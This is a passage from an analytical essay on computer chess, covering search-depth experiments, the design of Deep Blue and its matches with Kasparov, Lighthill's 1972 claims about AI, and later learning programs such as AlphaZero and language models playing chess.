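The first experiment showed no sign that the gain shrank with depth, and the second gave a slight hint of it from six plies on, but both had too few games to settle the question. In the first, the four-ply version scored 16 out of 20 against the three-ply version, a lead of 241 rating points, and the five-ply version scored 14½ against the four-ply, a lead of 168. The difference between these two gains comes from only 1½ game points. A score of 15 out of 20 is consistent with a true lead of anywhere from about 40 to 480 rating points, at 95% confidence. The averages are more reliable than the single steps because they use all the games, but Heinz rightly concludes that the data cannot show whether the gain was constant. He estimates that this would take at least 1,000 games per match.

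Heinz therefore ran a larger experiment, playing 14,650 games between versions of Fritz 6, a commercial program of 1999, whose search depths differed by one ply. The six-ply version led the five-ply version by 159 points, but the twelve-ply version led the eleven-ply version by only 84. As depth increased, the deeper version in each pair won less often but did not lose more often, and the share of draws rose from 30.5% to 52.4%. *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues, 1997) had looked for the same effect and reported that an extra ply was worth a score of roughly 80%. Heinz was the first to show, with enough self-play games, that the gain shrinks in chess. However, Fritz extended some lines and cut others short, so its search depths are not quite comparable with Belle's.

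An extra ply may also decide more games in self-play than it would against a person, because two copies of a program share an evaluation function and its blind spots. Hsu and colleagues avoid this problem by using the ratings of different programs, and report a gain of about 200 points per ply. But the programs that searched deeper were usually newer, and their programmers had improved them in other ways too.

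### What faster computers could buy

These measurements can be used to convert faster hardware into rating points. Making a program S times faster lets it search log S / log √35 plies deeper, if pruning is nearly perfect. For a millionfold speed-up, this is 6 / 0.772, or about 7.8 plies. At Thompson's rates, those plies would add roughly 1,700 to 1,900 rating points, enough to take a program from 1400 to well beyond any human player. At Heinz's rates, starting from five plies, they would add about 950, taking the same program to about 2350, short of a grandmaster. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how quickly the gain from each extra ply shrinks.

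The historical record allows a rougher test with a smaller speed-up. In three minutes, the average time for a tournament move, Deep Thought examined 135 million positions. That was 6,750 times Cichelli's ceiling of 20,000 for programs of the early 1970s, which corresponds to searching five plies deeper. By Thompson's figures, five extra plies should add 1,085 to 1,230 rating points. The actual gain from Chess 3.6 to Deep Thought was about 1,150.

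The match is too good, because if speed accounts for the whole gain, nothing remains for nearly twenty years of other improvements, some of which certainly helped. Heinz's first five steps add up to 695 points, about 60% of the gain, which seems a more believable share for speed. Even that is only a rough guide, because the two counts of positions do not measure quite the same thing, Chess 3.6 searched selectively, and no program orders its moves perfectly. Regan also notes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* that hash tables save work beyond what pruning saves.

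On any of these figures, faster computers still made programs stronger despite the combinatorial explosion. Each time computers became about six times as fast, programs could look roughly one ply further and play noticeably better. Hsu and colleagues relied on this relation in 1990 when they planned a machine a thousand times as fast as Deep Thought. They calculated that it would have a rating of 3400, some 800 points higher than Deep Thought's, based on a gain of 200 points for each of 3.9 extra plies. They assumed that the gain per ply would hold at depths where nobody had measured it. Kasparov told them that such a machine might beat most grandmasters, but not Karpov or himself.

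### What else improved

McCarthy had expected that a program would need chess ideas to play like a master. Belle reached a master's rating without them, and Deep Thought went well beyond it. Hsu and colleagues, who built Deep Thought, wrote that it "sees far but notices little, remembers everything but learns nothing". These programs showed that tree search with an evaluation function written by people could reach master strength without a new theory of how to represent chess knowledge.

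Better programming may have contributed to the improvement along with faster computers. Dan and Kathe Spracklen, who wrote the microcomputer program Sargon, estimated that speed accounted for 90% of the improvement by 1982 and better evaluation for 10%, but they did not base this on an experiment. Marsland agrees that much of the evidence from the 1970s points to hardware, but he also credits a better understanding of quiescence and improved encoding of chess knowledge. Opening libraries grew from 5,000 positions in Chess 4.0 to 375,000 in Belle. Their moves came from human play and required almost no search.

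Hitech's programmers had Hitech and Lotech, a version with less chess knowledge, play at depths from four to nine plies. Heinz reports that an extra ply was worth 195 points to Hitech and 232 to Lotech. Lotech may have gained more because deeper search can partly make up for missing knowledge, but with only sixteen games per match, the difference could be due to chance.

Selection also returned in a new form. In 1986 Hsu noticed that programs sometimes entered a long series of forced moves without calculating how it would end, and that the winner was just lucky. He devised the singular extension, which makes a program look further ahead wherever it finds only one good reply. For example, a player whose bishop is trapped has fewer and fewer ways to save it, and the extension follows the line until the bishop is captured. This does part of what McCarthy wanted by directing effort to the lines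 that matter, but the program identifies those lines from its own search results and has no concept of a trapped bishop. Hsu and colleagues date the end of "pure brute force" to 1987, when ChipTest won a championship with this method.

Deep Thought's makers also changed how the evaluation function got its weights, which programmers had usually set by hand. They took 900 games between human masters and had a program adjust about 120 weights so that the moves the masters chose would score higher than the ones they rejected. They judged the result at least as good as the hand-set functions of Hitech and Cray Blitz, but still behind those of the best commercial machines, on which people had spent many years. People still chose the features that the function weighed.

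Some positions still required what McCarthy had described. Marsland recalls a 1979 game between the programs Duchess and Chaos in which Duchess, after more than ten hours of play, made 21 bishop moves in a row to no purpose while Chaos moved its king back and forth. The organisers stopped the game after White's 111th move. Duchess needed a plan for winning a distant pawn, and Marsland doubted that many programs of 1991 would have done better. But a rating averages over many games, and few came down to an ending like that one, so programs could play at master strength by calculating accurately elsewhere while still handling some endings worse than a competent amateur.

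## Deep Blue and what it shows about Lighthill's claims

IBM hired Hsu and Murray Campbell, another of Deep Thought's builders, in 1989 to build Deep Blue, a chess computer that could beat the world champion. Deep Blue played Kasparov in Philadelphia in February 1996 and, after a major revision, in New York in May 1997.

### The two matches

| Game | 1996, White | 1996, result | 1997, White | 1997, result |
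|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won | Kasparov | Kasparov won |
| 2 | Kasparov | Kasparov won | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won |
| 3 | Deep Blue | Draw | Kasparov | Draw |
| 4 | Kasparov | Draw | Deep Blue | Draw |
| 5 | Deep Blue | Kasparov won | Kasparov | Draw |
| 6 | Kasparov | Kasparov won | Deep Blue | Deep Blue won |
| Score | | Kasparov 4–2 | | Deep Blue 3½–2½ |

Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion at tournament speed when it won the first game in Philadelphia. Kasparov then studied the machine's play, found weaknesses and won three of the other five games. By the end of the last game, Deep Blue's pieces were jammed in a corner and it could do little but shuffle its king. It lacked a plan, a weakness Levy had also exploited in a chess program in 1978.

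*Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six in the rematch. His rating was 2820, his highest yet. After the first match, the AI researcher Drew McDermott had told his students that computers would need many years to challenge the best players. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), he admitted that he had been wrong.

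Kasparov won the first game of the rematch much as he had planned. In the second he aimed for a closed position, where pawns block the lines and programs usually play badly. Deep Blue slowly restricted his pieces. It could then have moved its queen to b6 to win material, but on move 37 it put a bishop on e4, which left Kasparov no counterplay. He later praised the machine for "a very human sense of danger", but at the time he suggested that a human might have chosen the move, because he thought only the world's best players could find it.

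Schaeffer and Plaat give a simpler explanation for the bishop move. Deep Blue spent about fifteen minutes on it, where it normally took three. The queen move had been its first choice, but that move's value fell as the deeper search found what Kasparov would get in return. The bishop move kept the gains without giving Kasparov that compensation, and Deep Blue searched deeply enough to find all of this. Kasparov resigned eight moves later. Over lunch the next day, he learned that he could have drawn by perpetual check. He had missed the line, and it was slightly too deep for Deep Blue to find.

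Kasparov demanded printouts of the machine's analysis. According to *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007), IBM declined during the match and handed them over the day after it ended. Joel Benjamin, the grandmaster on IBM's team, said that nobody would expect a human opponent to reveal his analysis during a match. McDermott compared the request to bugging the hotel room where Kasparov talked strategy with his assistants. Nobody has produced evidence of interference. Kasparov had better grounds for complaining about the conditions. IBM, his opponent, also organised and funded the match, although the Association for Computing Machinery officiated. IBM's team could study his published games, while he knew very little about the new machine. He asked for another match, but IBM retired Deep Blue instead.

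Kasparov missed at least one win in game 4, and analysts later found another in game 5. In game 6 he advanced a pawn to h6 on his seventh move, which allowed a well-known knight sacrifice. He resigned after 19 moves. Schaeffer and Plaat think he mixed up the order of two moves. Kasparov later said he chose the line on purpose, because he believed a program would not give up a knight without a concrete gain. Deep Blue's opening book contained the move, so the program did not need to work out whether the sacrifice was sound.

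A score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a rating lead of about 58 points, but six games, one of them lost in the opening, cannot show that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Kasparov led 6½–5½ over the two matches together.

### How the machine chose its moves

*Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2002) describes the 1997 machine, an IBM supercomputer with 30 processors, each of which controlled 16 purpose-built chess chips, for a total of 480. Schaeffer and Plaat give 512 chips, but the designers' count is more reliable. One processor searched the first few plies and distributed the resulting positions among the others. These searched further and passed the positions they reached to the chips, which searched the last few plies and applied the evaluation function.

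IBM advertised that Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second. The speed varied with the kind of position, and the designers' paper gives an average of 126 million during the match. At that rate Deep Blue examined nearly 23 billion positions in three minutes, about 170 times as many as Deep Thought. Its full-width search reached an average of 12.2 plies in that time. These figures are consistent, because even with perfect ordering alpha-beta must score about 3.7 billion final positions to cover twelve plies and 66 billion to cover thirteen.

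Deep Blue looked much further ahead along forcing lines. It kept a running credit for each side, added to it whenever that side had few good replies, and searched a line more deeply once the credit was large enough. This method built on the singular extension Hsu devised for the earlier machines.

Hsu wrote that the team at first stressed search speed, and that he had wanted to see what a machine like Belle could do if it ran a thousand times as fast. The priorities later changed, and the team called chip speed "secondary" in its slides for the Hot Chips conference. The team set out to put every evaluation term from chess books on the chip, and to add new terms for every known weakness of computers.

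The finished chip recognised about 8,000 features of a position, from a particular piece on a particular square to complicated patterns, and added up their values. The team set most of these values by hand. In this respect Deep Blue relied more on human judgement than Deep Thought, whose makers had used a program to fit most of the values.

Benjamin worked on the machine full time from August 1996, playing against it and pointing out where its judgement was wrong. The programmers wrote new features in response. He and three other grandmasters also prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions. Outside the book, the machine gave a bonus to moves that had done well in a collection of 700,000 games between strong players. In the second game of the rematch, its first nine moves came from the book, and the collection influenced its choices up to move 19. For endings with five pieces or fewer,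 it had tables of exact results. Computers had calculated these by working backwards from checkmate, so the tables were one large body of chess knowledge that no person had supplied.

### Level of play

Lighthill dated his survey July 1972 and tried to look twenty-five years ahead, so Deep Blue's win came two months before the end of that period. If the chess page meant that programs would stay at amateur strength, it was wrong, and Belle had already shown this in 1983 by passing the master threshold. The arguments about printouts and missed draws don't change this conclusion, because an amateur rated 1500 should score about one point in 2,000 games against a player rated 2820, and Deep Blue scored five and a half in twelve.

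Lighthill's published text sets no limit on how strong chess programs could become, so the failed forecast comes from a reading of the report and not from Lighthill himself. By 1997 it was also clear that the combinatorial explosion had not kept chess programs weak.

Before Deep Blue existed, Martin Lam, a former civil servant, went through the report claim by claim in *Lighthill 17 years on* (Lam, 1990) and judged that Lighthill had probably got more right than wrong. He noted that clever algorithms let chess programs search to depths that the combinatorial explosion would once have seemed to rule out, but he denied that minimax and alpha-beta pruning were part of AI. This makes Lighthill's pessimism about AI too hard to refute, because if good search methods don't count as AI, hardly any chess result could count against it. Lam partly acknowledged this problem, writing that if AI covers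 any technique for solving problems that would take intelligence in a person, then game playing and search do belong to it.

### Where the skill came from

Much of Deep Blue's design supports Lighthill's (1973) claim that people supply the intelligence in a chess program. People chose its 8,000 features and set most of their values, and grandmasters wrote its opening book, which supplied the move that decided the last game. Lam had made the same point about earlier programs, writing that the choice of features and weights "owes everything to an original human judgement".

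The improvement between the two matches also gives Lighthill some support. Deep Blue's score of two points out of six in 1996 put it about 120 rating points below Kasparov, and its score in 1997 put it 58 above him, a gain of nearly 180. According to IBM, the new machine was twice as fast. Doubling the speed adds about 0.4 of a ply to the search depth, which would raise the rating by 30 to 80 points at the gains per ply that Heinz and Hsu reported. The remaining 100 points or more could come from the new chess knowledge, or from luck, since scores over six games vary widely.

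However, nobody on the team could have beaten Kasparov. Benjamin was a strong grandmaster, but not a contender for the world title. If a program's success mainly reflects the skill that people put into its evaluation function, it is hard to explain how Deep Blue could play so much better than the people who wrote that function. The bishop move in the second game shows how search made this possible. People had programmed in the value of material, open lines and a safe king, but not the fact that winning material with the queen would be a mistake in that position. Deep Blue found this by searching, and at a shallower depth the same evaluation function had preferred the queen move.

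Lighthill did credit the computer with looking ahead, but he attributed success "primarily" to the evaluation function. McCarthy disputed this at the time, and the self-play experiments of Thompson and Heinz contradict it. Both the evaluation function and the machine's search were necessary, and Lighthill underrated the search.

Whether the machine's contribution deserves to be called intelligent is a separate question. Many commentators in 1997 said it did not, because Deep Blue searched blindly and understood nothing. McDermott thought this a bad argument. He wrote that any real explanation of intelligence must build it out of smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, such as the firing of a single neuron. Grandmasters do not notice themselves examining millions of positions, but they are unaware of most of what their brains do. A grandmaster's skill might consist largely of comparing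 the position with 10,000 others he has studied. People would call this insight because the right one "just occurs" to him, but a computer that checked the same 10,000 one by one would look as blind as Deep Blue.

If this is right, Lighthill was too quick to treat speed and intelligence as separate contributions, since enough fast, simple steps may add up to intelligent play. McDermott still called Deep Blue only "a little bit" intelligent, but his reason was that it was so narrow.

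In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2000), the philosopher Jack Copeland attributed the progress in computer chess since Turing's day much more to faster hardware than to advances in AI. He also held that the work leading to Deep Blue had taught researchers little or nothing about how people think, which Turing had hoped chess programs would help to explain. Hash tables, search extensions and Benjamin's corrections also contributed to the progress, so Copeland's first claim is too strong if it means that hardware did nearly everything. His second claim is harder to dispute. Hoekenga relates that the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found in 1938 that masters and grandmasters examine no more possibilities than the players just below them, but pick out the good ones sooner. Deep Blue reached their level by a different method, so its success could not explain theirs.

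Copeland's second point supports Lighthill, who had asked whether work on chess and robots contributed anything to the study of the brain. Lighthill had also asked whether it contributed to automation, and the evidence for his side is weaker on that question. IBM's *Deep Blue*, a page of company history, credits the machine's architecture with later uses in financial modelling and drug design. Those fields could mainly reuse the design of the parallel computer, since they had no use for a chip that scored chess positions.

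### Narrow and general programs

Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess. As McDermott pointed out, it could not recognise a chess piece or talk about the game it had just won. Its success therefore does not count against Lighthill's view that a general-purpose program was "as remote as ever". If anything, it fits his remark that programs did well in specialised fields when people built in enough knowledge of those fields.

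Deep Blue's victory does count against people who expected chess to require general intelligence. After winning his exhibition games against Deep Thought in 1989, Kasparov said that a computer able to beat the world champion could also write the best plays and know everything about history and literature. He took this as proof that no computer would ever beat the champion. Longuet-Higgins had made a more careful version of the same assumption in his comment on Lighthill's survey.

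Lighthill relied on the assumption too, when he told readers that chess programs could help them judge how near general machine intelligence was. His reasoning is partly sound, because a generally intelligent machine should be able to learn chess, so the weak play of 1972 was evidence that no such machine existed. But it was poor evidence of how long it would take to build one. Between 1972 and 1997 chess programs went from club level to beating the world champion, while general-purpose programs progressed far less.

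Lam accepted most of Lighthill's low opinion of the bridge category. The robots that had proved useful by 1990 sprayed paint and welded as their operators instructed, and he classed them as automation. He was less convinced by Lighthill's claim that AI had too little in common to deserve support as a single field. He also rejected the idea that the report had caused the failures it described, because AI research was going on worldwide. This argument is especially strong for chess, because the machines that led to Deep Blue were American and did not depend on British grants.

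### The manufacturers' motive

Lighthill remarked that computer manufacturers wanted a spectacular chess win to help sell their machines. He did not mean this as a forecast, but it describes what happened in 1997 better than anything he wrote about the programs.

Michelle Sawatka, who worked on the rematch campaign at IBM's publicity agency, told PR News' *Deep Blue Publicity Roll to Continue?* that IBM held the rematch mainly because it "expected to generate the interest that it did". IBM estimated that the 1996 match had brought it more than $250 million in free advertising. The rematch cost about $5 million, according to Business Standard. The engineers had other reasons, and Hsu had been working on the problem since graduate school, but IBM's motive for paying for the matches was close to the one Lighthill named.

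It is less clear whether the publicity sold computers. EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* states that sales of supercomputers boomed. Tech Monitor, writing soon after the match, found little evidence that IBM had exploited its win, and no products yet from the technology. IBM's share price did rise by more than four dollars after the second game.

### Learning and generality after Deep Blue

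Lighthill wrote that learning programs were not considered applicable to chess "at present", and for the strongest programs this stayed largely true through 1997. It is no longer true. In December 2017 David Silver and colleagues at Google's DeepMind presented AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Starting from the rules and random play, AlphaZero trained a neural network on millions of games against itself. The network scored positions and suggested which moves to search. In 100 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest, though it examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Critics objected that the time limits had handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a longer match under fairer conditions. The same method learned Go and shogi, a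 Japanese relative of chess, with a separate network for each game. Stockfish's programmers added a neural network in 2020, and in 2024 they released a version without any hand-written evaluation function. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search, but it now learns its evaluation function, the part of a chess program in which Lighthill located the human intelligence. In IoT World Today's *25 Years Ago Today* (2022), Campbell credited machine learning with most of the progress in AI since his machine's win.

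Large language models, which learn mainly from text, can play chess although nobody designed them as chess programs. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data-science competitions, held a knockout tournament for these general-purpose programs, and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 by 4–0 in the final. Magnus Carlsen, a former world champion who commented on the games, put o3's rating at roughly 1200 and Grok 4's at 800. By his estimate, o3, which could also write essays and computer code, played at about the level that Mac Hack had reached in 1967. Newer models have since replaced both o3 and Grok 4.
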